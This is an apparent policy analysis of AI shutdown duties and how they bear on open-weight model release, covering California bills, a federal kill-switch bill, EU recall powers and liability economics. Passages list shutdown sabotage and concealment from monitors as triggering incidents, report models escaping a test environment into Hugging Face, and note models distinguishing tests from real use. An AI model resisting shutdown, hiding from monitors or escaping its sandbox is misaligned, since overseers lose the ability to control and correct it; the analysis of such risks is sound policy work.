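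The enacted law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), omits the disclosure. It lists ten topics that a large developer's published safety framework must cover, and the ability to shut down a model is not one of them. The law also doesn't require that information in incident reports or in the transparency reports that accompany new models. The framework must describe how the developer responds to critical safety incidents, so a host could mention an off-switch there, but it doesn't have to.

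SB 53 applies to open-weight models in other ways. It defines "deploy" as making a model available for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which includes publishing the weights. A developer that publishes a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must therefore publish a transparency report before or at the same time as the weights. The framework requirement applies only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue from any kind of business.

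### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, goes further than either California bill because it would let a federal official order a shutdown. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, would have 90 days from enactment to write a rule. The rule would require covered companies to maintain the technical capability to:

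- stop inference, meaning stop running the model to produce answers;
- end users' access;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose certain risks;
- shut the model down.

The Secretary must also consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. Anthropic took a similar step in June 2026, when it sent risky requests to an older model. All these steps require control of the machines that run the model.

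The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- unintended conduct by the model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the model of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
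- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming" (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws) or other structured testing. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in late July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The exclusion could cause disputes over similar incidents. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the exclusion ends when a model escapes. A company could reply that the whole episode happened during "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

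A company that receives an order must carry it out, preserve the weights and operating records, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The Secretary then checks compliance, by audit or inspection if necessary. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force while the request is pending. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Violating an emergency order can cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

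### Which companies the Act covers

A company is a "covered entity" only if it meets three conditions. It must operate the technology or a system that incorporates it. It must make the technology available to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". And, with its affiliates, it must have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. The technology must be an AI system whose development used computing worth more than $100 million. Companies that offer it only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

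A company that only publishes weights almost certainly does not meet this test. An interface and a hosted service both leave the model on the provider's machines, unlike a download, although one could argue that a download page is a "similar mechanism". Most publishers would also struggle to earn $500 million from weights they release for free.

In an interview reproduced by his office in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. He called them a difficult problem but did not rule out including them in an alert system later.

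Lieu's statement is right about companies that only publish models, but too broad about the models themselves. The definition does not require a covered entity to have developed the model. If a large cloud company earned $500 million in a year from serving someone else's open-weight model, and that model was expensive enough to fall under the definition, the cloud company would need to be able to stop its own service. The bill would affect the use of an open-weight model without placing any duty on the developer that published it.

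The definition can also change quickly, because the Secretary must update by rule who and what the law covers within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The factors to consider include "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available", but the clause does not specify whether publication should lead to more or less regulation. A Secretary could decide that published models need less regulation because nobody can switch them off, or more for the same reason. If a rule made publishers covered entities without limiting the duty to copies they control, they could not comply, which is what critics of shutdown duties fear.

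Some of the bill's other wording could have odd results. The revenue test counts revenue from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that means a single model, a company's newest model is exempt until at least the January after its release, because it earned nothing the year before. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, would have been exempt that month. If the phrase covers all of a company's qualifying models together, the problem mostly disappears. The cost test uses the "prevailing" price of cloud computing without fixing a date, whereas SB 1047 used prices at the start of training. If officials apply current prices, a model that cost $150 million to train is no longer covered once computing becomes a third cheaper. The bill also doesn't mention derivatives, so it is unclear whether a cheaply fine-tuned version of an expensive model would meet the cost test.

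On August 6 Lieu said that Congress needed to pass the bill before the end of the year. If the bill is not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to introduce it again.

### California's second attempt

Two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom revived part of it (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, gave state officials until November 16 to assess several possible changes to the law. One would require a "kill switch" for frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models, with ongoing checks by independent organisations that it worked. The order did not define a kill switch or specify which copies the switch had to stop.

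The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the report's proposal for stopping dangerous models. Companies would prepare risk-containment protocols for shutting down their models if necessary, and an independent party would verify the protocols. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026), this power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. The company would therefore get the first chance to act, as under SB 1047, but officials could overrule it.

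This arrangement suits a hosted model. A company could agree with its verifier on several stages of containment, such as blocking one ability, then suspending risky users, and finally closing the whole service. The verifier could test each stage on part of the service without cutting off every customer.

The recommendations, as the governor's office lists them, make no separate provision for published weights. "Their models" could mean either the models a company made or the copies it runs, and a verifier would have to know which. If the duty covers only the copies a developer controls, a developer that also publishes its weights can pass the test by closing its service. If it covers every copy, no honest verifier could approve a published model, because copies would keep running after the test.

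A future bill could settle this by borrowing SB 1047's wording. The state has some time to do so, because the report changes no law and Newsom has offered it as a blueprint for legislation. He leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign any bill. The state agency that approves the independent verifiers also has until May 1, 2027 to publish its criteria.

### What withdrawal and recall mean in the EU

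European Union law already provides for requests to recall AI models. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The provider is normally the company that developed the model and put it on the market. Although these measures are called requests, a provider that ignores one can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make the provider's promises binding instead of requesting measures.

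Under the Act, the Commission can ask for a recall only if the measure is "necessary and appropriate". Unlike the American bill, the Act doesn't list incidents that must happen first, so the Commission has more discretion and it is harder for the provider to predict when it might face a recall.

The Act defines a recall as any measure "aiming to achieve" the return of an AI system to its provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. A withdrawal is a measure aimed at preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Both definitions concern a measure's aim, so a provider does not have to get every copy back. In the ordinary sense, Microsoft never recalled VibeVoice, since copies remained in use. If Microsoft had also asked everyone with a copy to delete it, that might have been a recall in the EU's sense, even if few did.

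Both definitions also refer to AI *systems*, whereas Article 93 concerns *models*. Under the Act, a chatbot is a system and the weights behind it are part of a model. The Commission would presumably apply the definitions to models by analogy. If it followed the wording closely, recall would cover models made available to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital running a downloaded model would be a deployer, but a hobbyist running the same model at home would not.

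These powers also apply to open-source models, because the Act's exemption for some open models does not limit Article 93. The exemption removes the duties to write technical documentation and to give information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, the developer must use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", a class that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

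The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. A European recall of published weights is therefore now legally possible, though it could not retrieve copies that others have already downloaded.

### The same $150 million model at three companies

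Suppose three companies each spent $150 million on computing to train a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and each earned $600 million last year. The first only hosts its model and earned the money from that service. The second only publishes the weights and earned the money by selling phones. The third does both and earned the money from its hosted service. All three operate in California and have users in the EU. The table shows what each text would require them to be able to stop.

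| Text | Hosts only | Publishes only | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early June 2024 | All its copies, including those on rented machines | Its own copies, and some released copies in very large data centres unless it used a public licence | All its copies, and the same released copies |
| SB 1047, final version | Its hosted and internal copies | Its internal copies | Its hosted and internal copies, but not downloads |
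| SB 53, as enacted | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Its hosted service | Nothing | Its hosted service; downloads unclear |
| California's 2026 proposal | Its hosted service | Unclear | Its hosted service; downloads unclear |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Its service in the EU, if asked | The supply of downloads in the EU, with an attempt to recall copies | Both, with an unclear amount of effort |

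The phone company is a large developer under SB 53 because the law counts all of the company's revenue, so it must publish a safety framework. It is not a covered entity under the AI Kill Switch Act, which counts only revenue from the technology.

The Act's requirements are hardest to work out for a company that both hosts a model and publishes its weights. The hosted service makes the company a covered entity, which must be able to "shut down such technology". The bill defines the technology as an AI system developed at a certain cost, without limiting it to the copies the company runs, so on a broad reading the duty covers every downloaded copy. The clause on notifying users gives this reading some support, because it applies only "to the extent practicable", while the shutdown requirement has no such limit. A lawyer could argue that Congress would have limited the shutdown requirement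 too if it had wanted to.

Courts are still more likely to adopt the narrow reading. The required capabilities mostly concern accounts, access and running a service, and a company becomes covered by offering a service. Courts are also reluctant to read a law as requiring the impossible when another reading is available. Lieu's statement also supports the narrow reading, though a court might give little weight to a sponsor's television interview.

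Relying on that would be an expensive risk for the company. Suppose the Secretary orders it to shut the model down, and it closes its service within an hour. It must then confirm that it has carried out the order, while strangers are still running the weights. If the Secretary takes the broad view, the maximum fine reaches $600 million after 30 days, as much as the company earned from the model in a year. An order that named the hosted service would avoid the problem, but the company cannot know beforehand how an official will word an order in an emergency.

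The company could escape the uncertainty by permanently closing its hosted service and only publishing the weights. The bill would stop covering the company after a calendar year without enough revenue from the model, even though nobody could stop the copies in use outside the company. Cloud companies might serve the model instead, but the bill would cover each one only if it earned $500 million from the model. The bill would give the company a reason to abandon the only form of release it could still shut down.

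Limiting the duty to copies "controlled by" the covered entity, as SB 1047 did, would remove the uncertainty about downloads. Companies would still have an incentive to stop hosting, because a company that only publishes weights has no service that needs a shutdown switch. To address that incentive, legislators would have to regulate the decision to publish, using the separate powers that some laws give officials over unreleased models.

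## Does a shutdown duty amount to a ban on open release?

Critics of SB 1047 argued that a duty to be able to shut models down would in effect ban developers from publishing weights. In full, the argument runs:

1. The law requires a developer to be able to halt every copy of a model.
2. Nobody can halt every copy of a published model.
3. A developer may not release a model that it cannot halt as the law requires.
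4. The law therefore bans the open release of every model it covers.

If the three premises are true, the conclusion follows, no matter how harmless the model is or what the legislators intended. But few of the bill's critics made the whole argument, and several who complained about a "kill switch" were worried about something else.

### What the critics of SB 1047 objected to

The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li predicted that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community" because programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if they feared that someone might delete it (*‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li, 2024). Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, had nearly the opposite concern. He said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that developers who release their code cannot track other people's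 changes or make sure that an off-switch still works.

Li's worry and Lemley's cannot both be right about the same copy of a model. If nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, the people who have it need not fear losing it, and the problem falls on the developer, who must obey the law. Only Lemley's point supports the argument that a shutdown duty amounts to a ban on open release.

Two investment firms, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against the bill. State Senator Scott Wiener, its author, replied in a letter on July 1, 2024, SafeSecureAI's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He rejected the claim, among others, that the kill switch and safety evaluations "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". A coalition letter from June, on the website of the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), described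 the bill as gradually phasing out open-source AI near the frontier.

Other opponents were more concerned about legal liability. Andrew Ng, who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, mentioned shutdown only in passing in *Blenders Versus Bombs* and focused on the risk that builders of large models would be liable for other people's misuse. Mozilla (2024), EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which all have a direct interest in open models, sent Wiener a joint letter on August 8 that did not mention the shutdown requirement. They probably thought the June amendments had dealt with it, or that liability mattered more.

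### Whether the duty covers every copy

Wiener replied to the two firms that the shutdown requirement applied only to models within the developer's control. He said this had always been his intent, and that recent amendments had made it "crystal clear".

The June amendments were less clear because they applied the condition about control only to derivatives. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed this out on August 2, arguing that the requirement covered every covered model "whether in the control of the developer or not". The firm was right about the flaw, and legislators then added the missing condition.

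After that change, the argument's first premise was false. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that people who thought open models could not comply "have that backwards", because a developer did not have to shut down copies outside its control. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already made the same point to Li in *Dear Fei-Fei*.

Andreessen Horowitz also objected that hackers could exploit the kill switch. That would be a serious problem for a stop signal trained into the weights, but a developer could have met the final requirement by being able to stop the machines running its own copies. The firm's other objection was that developers would have to build a switch for every model, because the switch had to be ready before training, when they could not know whether the model would be covered. But a company planning to spend more than $100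 million on computing has to budget for it, so it would usually know.

The argument would still have force against the AI Kill Switch Act or California's 2026 proposal if officials read either one as covering downloads.

### What happens when a developer cannot comply

In practice, nobody can halt every copy of a published model. A developer might get rid of every copy of a model that hardly anyone had noticed, but it could not promise this in advance.

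Whether a developer may release a model it cannot halt depends on the kind of duty the law creates. SB 1047 required developers to have the shutdown capability before training began. If that requirement had covered all copies, a developer would have broken the law as soon as a stranger downloaded the weights, even if the model never caused harm. A law could instead require developers only to halt a model when ordered. Developers could then lawfully publish the weights, and would break the law only if an order came. A cautious company might treat both laws as bans, but a company that thought an order unlikely could publish under the second.

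Even a complete ban would apply only to the models the law covers. Wiener noted in July 2024 that no publicly released model had used 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, so the bill would not have covered any open model then available. Andreessen Horowitz replied that models were growing quickly, and cited an estimate that the computing used in training rose 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, developers would go from 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to 10<sup>26</sup> in

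$$\frac{\ln(10/3)}{\ln 4.1}\approx 0.85\text{ years},$$

or about ten months. The firm also listed three existing models above 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, as though the bill already covered them. But that lower threshold applied to the computing used to fine-tune a covered model, not to train a new one.

The $100 million cost threshold would have slowed the bill's expansion to more models as computing became cheaper. Mowshowitz was confident that 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost less than $100 million by 2027. So the bill would probably have kept covering only the most expensive models, which is roughly what "the frontier" meant in the coalition letter.

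### The dilemma for legislators

A shutdown duty that covers every copy of a model forbids publishing its weights, because no one can halt every copy after publication. If the duty covers only the copies the developer controls, the developer can publish the weights and still comply by stopping its own servers, while everyone else's copies keep running.

Mowshowitz defended SB 1047 against the charge that it banned open models, but he was unhappy that its shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controls. He called this limit a "special exemption" for open models and warned that people might one day need to shut down a published model and be unable to. A developer could answer that the law treats all developers alike, since each must stop the copies it controls. But Mowshowitz's complaint is about the result, and he is right that the law provides less protection against a published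 model.

Legislators can avoid part of the dilemma by putting the duty on whoever runs a copy of the model rather than whoever trained it, as the AI Kill Switch Act would for some large cloud companies. Such a duty doesn't ban publication, and it covers many of the copies that serve large numbers of people, but it leaves out small operators and people running the model at home. A duty to try to recall copies, as in the EU, also avoids a ban, but a developer can fulfil it without stopping most copies.

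### Whether publishing becomes a way out

Under SB 1047, a company would have gained very little by publishing a model to escape the shutdown duty, even though published copies were exempt. It would still have had to write a safety protocol, test the model, pay for audits and be able to shut down its own copies. The shutdown duty is easy to meet because any host can already turn off its servers. Few companies would avoid it by publishing their best model, since every cloud company could then compete to sell that model.

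The incentive to publish would be stronger under a law such as the AI Kill Switch Act, with expensive outside checks and fines of up to $20 million a day. Even then, a company that earns $600 million from hosting would give up that income only if it expected very large costs. A company that makes its money elsewhere, for example by selling phones, has less to lose by publishing, so a small legal advantage could be enough to persuade it.

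Customers may respond more strongly than developers. Andreessen Horowitz warned in 2024 that startups could suddenly lose a model they relied on if California's attorney general obtained a shutdown order. Under the final wording, this risk applied only to hosted models, not downloaded ones. A business that lost Claude Fable 5 for nineteen days in June 2026 had good reason to consider a model that nobody could turn off. A shutdown duty limited to controlled copies could therefore increase demand for open models, the reverse of what Li expected, although nobody has measured the effect.

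### Liability for what strangers do with a model

Many critics of SB 1047 made the more modest claim that the bill allowed open release but made it so risky that developers would stop. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, called this the "natural response" to holding the original developer liable for misuse. Limiting the shutdown duty to controlled copies does not answer this objection, because the developer can still be liable for copies it no longer controls.

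The final bill required developers to take reasonable care that neither their models nor derivatives of them posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on critical infrastructure. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with less than $10 million of computing had no duties under the bill. This threshold protected hobbyists and small companies, but it left the original developer that published the weights responsible for the fine-tuned model.

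Mozilla and its co-signatories compared this to expecting the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody would write a ransom note with it. The comparison works for harms that a model makes only slightly easier. A week after their letter, Wiener accepted amendments that addressed much of the complaint. As Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a developer would be liable only if it had caused or "materially enabled" the harm. If a criminal could have built an equally dangerous model without the developer's help, the developer would not be responsible. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk.

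Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, still objected to the amended bill. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he called it "a kind of purgatory for open models" and expected its liability rules to make open release difficult or impossible for future frontier models. He feared that courts would in practice hold developers liable even when they had been careful. He also asked which steps against harmful fine-tuning would count as "reasonable" if they made the model worse. Tamper-resistant training, for example, can make a model considerably less useful.

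How much SB 1047 would have deterred developers depends on how much it added to their existing liability, and Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz disagreed about that. Wiener told the two investment firms that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whatever the model's size, whereas only the attorney general could sue under SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz replied that software contracts often block negligence claims for purely economic loss. That reply is weaker when a model contributes to deaths or when the victims had no contract with the developer.

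A simple calculation shows how liability could stop a useful release. Suppose a developer gains *b* from publishing a model, other people gain *S*, and there is a probability *p* of a disaster that costs society *H* and the developer *L*. If the developer considers only its own finances, it publishes when

$$b>pL,$$

but publication benefits society as a whole when

$$b+S>pH.$$

Under SB 1047, the developer of a model that cost $150 million in computing would have faced a fine of up to 10% of that, or $15 million, for a first violation. If a disaster causes $500 million of damage and the developer has to pay for all of it, *L* is $515 million. A developer that gains $20 million from publishing will hold the model back once *p* is above about 3.9%. But if other people gain another $200 million, publication is worthwhile for society until *p* reaches 44%. Between those two figures, liability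 prevents a release that would do more good than harm on average. Open models are especially prone to this problem because so much of their benefit goes to people who pay the developer nothing.

For a much larger disaster, liability deters too little. If a model helps to start a pandemic that costs $100 billion, a company with assets of $1 billion can lose only $1 billion, so it has a financial reason to ignore most of the harm. Liability can therefore deter useful releases of moderately risky models and still fail to deter the release of an extremely dangerous one.

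The same rule also burdens publishers more than hosts, because a host can still reduce *p* after release, while a publisher must take nearly all its precautions beforehand. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Fortune (2024) that public and philanthropic organisations might also train models covered by the bill. Such an organisation has no profits from the model to pay for a lawsuit.

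Because SB 1047 never became law, nobody knows how many developers would have held models back. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that Meta had decided in 2024 not to release a Llama model in the EU because of European regulation. Meta's decision shows that legal risk can keep an open model out of a market, but the European rules differed from the liability in SB 1047.

### Telling a ban from a condition or a deterrent

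People have used "ban" for rules that leave developers with very different choices.

| Kind of rule | What the developer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nothing would make publication lawful | A duty to be able to halt every copy |
| Condition | Publish after meeting a requirement | Mandatory safety tests |
| Deterrent | Publish, and pay if harm follows | Liability for derivatives |

The final SB 1047 combined a condition on open release with a deterrent. According to the bill's supporters in SafeSecureAI's *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a developer could open-source any covered model once it had conducted safety tests and reached a reasonable judgement about the model's risks.

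A condition that no developer can meet is a ban in practice. If a law required proof that no future fine-tune could cause harm, nobody could lawfully publish a capable model. A requirement of reasonable care is less strict, but it could have the same effect on some models. A developer could probably show that publishing a mediocre model was reasonable, but would find this much harder for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon with its safeguards removed. Ball's remark about the frontiers of the future therefore seems fair, although the law would restrict models because of their abilities and not simply because they were open.

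### The open letter of July 2026

The dispute returned two years later over restrictions that had little to do with shutdown. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, and reports suggested that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and organisations responded on July 24 with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator.

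Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American developer of closed models that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Willison noted in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that the letter had 235 signatories by August 2, including Amazon. Microsoft's August copy of the letter (2026) had a longer list, which still did not include Anthropic.

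The signatories accept the ban argument's main premise, that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still argue that governments should not prohibit open weights, because defenders against cyberattacks also need capable models and because a few closed models would be single points of failure. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" but don't say whether mandatory testing would be one. They don't discuss a duty to shut models down.

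On July 27, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He also thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for safety, since a ban on legitimate businesses is unlikely to affect criminals and terrorists.

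Amodei asked for three other measures:

- tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China;
- action against industrial-scale distillation;
- mandatory safety testing, before release, of all sufficiently capable models, both open and closed.

He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon while a defence could take years. He wanted tests to determine whether an open model was too risky, and he thought less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, could be exempt.

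Mike Masnick, the editor of the technology site Techdirt, replied in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that Anthropic would in effect ban whatever makes open-weight models worth having. He mainly objected to the proposed action against distillation. If tests can find dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, he argued, restricting distillation adds nothing to safety and only hinders cheaper competitors. Amodei had said it was meant to slow an authoritarian government's progress toward powerful AI. Masnick is right that the measure would also protect Anthropic from competition, but that doesn't make it a ban on open release. It would apply equally to distilled models that are kept closed, and developers could still publish models they had trained in other ways.

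Masnick was less critical of testing. He accepted that there were legitimate reasons for it but warned that legal requirements could become box-checking that only the largest companies could afford. The programmer Xe Iaso went further, arguing in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (2026) that advocating "what amounts to a ban" is the same as advocating a ban. That is true of a requirement that no open model could meet, but Amodei did not propose a pass mark, so it is unclear whether any open model could meet his. Many could probably pass if they were tested only as released, but with current methods the most capable ones might all fail if they also had to remain safe after determined tampering.

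A test could also become an obstacle if it delayed release. Fortune (2026) reported that the technology investor David Sacks called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues of models awaiting approval. A queue would delay hosted models too, but it could be worse for a small open developer whose model would be out of date by the time it was approved. An exemption for less capable models would spare many of those developers the wait.

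Both sides had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to hosted models and has published no weights. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and many of the other signatories sell services built on open models. These interests are a reason to examine the arguments closely, but they don't show which side is right.

### When a ban might be justified

Someone who supports restricting dangerous models could agree that a shutdown duty covering every copy is a ban, but argue that some models should be banned. Ball concedes part of this. He wrote that if models became dangerous enough, anyone could strip the safeguards from open ones, and companies would publish them anyway, a law like SB 1047 would be among the mildest ways to prevent foreseeable harm. In August 2024, he did not yet believe any of these conditions held, except that safeguards were easy to remove.

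A shutdown duty is a poor way to ban dangerous models, because developers cannot recall harmless models either. A duty that covered every copy of every model above a computing threshold would forbid the release of a model that took a lot of computing to train but was useless to criminals, while allowing the release of a model below the threshold that gave them real help. People who want to ban dangerous models should therefore support a law that explicitly restricts publication and applies to models based on what they can do.

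That supporter then needs evidence that the particular model, after the changes its users could make, would help people cause grave harm, and that those people could not get similar help elsewhere. They also need to show that the harm prevented would outweigh what researchers, businesses and defenders would lose. The case for keeping the weights private would be stronger if vetted users could get most of the benefit from a hosted version.

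The ban would also have to keep the ability out of reach for long enough to matter. If a developer in another country published an equally capable model a month later, an American ban would have delayed access by only a month. Amodei accepts that testing would need to be global to be effective, and that this would require China's participation. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible, because preventing them is in China's interest too.

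## How much it matters that a release cannot be undone

How much a release's permanence should count depends on what the developer could learn by waiting and what people can already do without the model.

### Why waiting has a value of its own

Someone deciding whether to fell an old forest needs to do more than compare the price of the timber with the forest's expected value to visitors. The owner may learn next year that the forest is worth more than it seems, and felling the trees now would destroy the chance to act on that news. Economists call the worth of that chance option value. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that this kind of comparison leaves it out.

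Option value exists even for an owner who doesn't mind taking risks. It requires only that one choice is hard to reverse and that the owner may learn something that would change the decision. Publishing weights clearly meets the first condition, since a developer that hosts a model can publish it later but cannot recall weights it has already published. People disagree about whether it meets the second.

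### A worked example

Suppose a developer thinks its model is benign with probability 0.9, in which case publishing it brings society a benefit of 100. With probability 0.1 it is dangerous, and publishing it causes a loss of 1,500. (All these numbers are invented.) Publishing now is worth

$$0.9\times 100-0.1\times 1500=-60.$$

Never releasing the model is worth 0, so a developer that had to choose between the two for good would keep it private.

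The developer could instead host the model for some months and publish it only if no danger appears. If the model is benign, the delay costs 20 of the benefit. If it is dangerous, the developer finds out, limits the loss to 50 and never publishes. Hosting first is worth

$$0.9\times 80-0.1\times 50=67.$$

If equally capable open models already exist, a criminal who couldn't get this one would usually use another, so both losses fall to a tenth. Publishing now is then worth 90 − 15 = 75, and hosting first is worth 72 − 0.5 = 71.5. The developer should publish now, because hosting first gives up 18 in benefits to prevent 14.5 in losses.

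Finally, go back to the original losses, but suppose hosting reveals the danger only 30% of the time. Otherwise the developer publishes a dangerous model in the belief that it is safe. Hosting first is then worth

$$72-0.1\,(0.3\times 50+0.7\times 1500)=-34.5.$$

That is better than publishing at once but worse than never releasing the model.

A single inequality covers these cases. Let *m* be the fraction of the original losses that the release would add to what would happen anyway, and *q* the chance that hosting reveals the danger. Hosting first beats publishing now when

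$$145\,mq>18.$$

The left side is the harm that waiting is expected to prevent, and the right side is the expected loss from the delay. If hosting always reveals the danger, waiting is better when *m* is above about 12%. If hosting reveals it 30% of the time, the threshold rises to 41%. If either *m* or *q* is close to zero, there is no reason to wait, even though publication is permanent. People who agree that nobody can recall a published model can therefore still disagree about whether to publish it.

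A developer could also host the model indefinitely. If the hosted version provided half the benefit, and the host could still limit the loss to 50 whenever the danger appeared, hosting would be worth 45 − 5 = 40. That is less than the value of a successful trial followed by publication, but much more than the value of a trial that usually misses the danger.

### What hosting can reveal

Hosting a model sometimes reveals problems quickly. Amazon researchers bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. In the meantime, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI examined it. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the latest leading models.

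But eleven days is a short trial. NTIA's 2024 report on open models quoted an estimate that substantial research on a model's effects in society takes weeks, months or sometimes years. People planning serious harm also have a reason to wait for the weights rather than use a server that logs their requests. Before release, testers can look for dangers that ordinary customers don't encounter, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities. Nobody has measured *q*, and it probably varies a lot between kinds of harm.

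### Estimating marginal risk

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk, which is *m* in the example. An assessor first picks a specific threat, such as fraudulent emails aimed at hospital staff, then works out how large that risk is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The assessor then gathers evidence of what open models add, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

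Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was too incomplete to determine the marginal risk of open models. They thought these models added little to automated searches for software flaws, but considerably to the production of fake sexual images of real people.

Their judgement about software flaws is now out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as among the largest jumps in these skills that AISI has seen. Publishing a model with those abilities would add far more risk than publishing the open models of 2024 did.

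In the example, equally capable open models reduced the losses but left the benefit at 100. Honest users could also get much of that benefit from the existing models. If the benefit, the harm from delay and the losses all fall to a tenth, publishing now is worth −6 and hosting first is worth 6.7, so waiting is better again. The availability of equally capable models is therefore a good argument for publishing only if the new model offers honest users more than it offers criminals. For example, it might be cheaper to run or work better in a neglected language.

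### From monitoring to voluntary testing

The US government adopted marginal risk as a standard in July 2024. President Biden had ordered a study of open-weight models the previous October, and NTIA published it as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). After receiving 332 public comments, NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, measure how long open models take to match closed ones, and be ready to restrict access if necessary.

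NTIA recommended waiting to restrict models, whereas Arrow and Fisher's argument favours delaying irreversible decisions. Under NTIA's policy, the government could still restrict future models, but developers went on making irreversible decisions about current ones. NTIA recognised this problem, warning that evidence to justify a restriction might emerge only after someone had developed or released a dangerous model. Its policy made sense as long as each model published in the meantime carried little risk. A government can lift a restriction later, although Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench rules that don't work.

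President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but some of the monitoring has continued. Trump's AI Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing office, to evaluate leading Chinese models, according to its parent agency, NIST. CAISI now publishes the kind of comparison between open and closed models that NTIA wanted. Although NTIA also recommended thresholds for action, CAISI's reports on individual models measure abilities but don't set a level at which the government would act.

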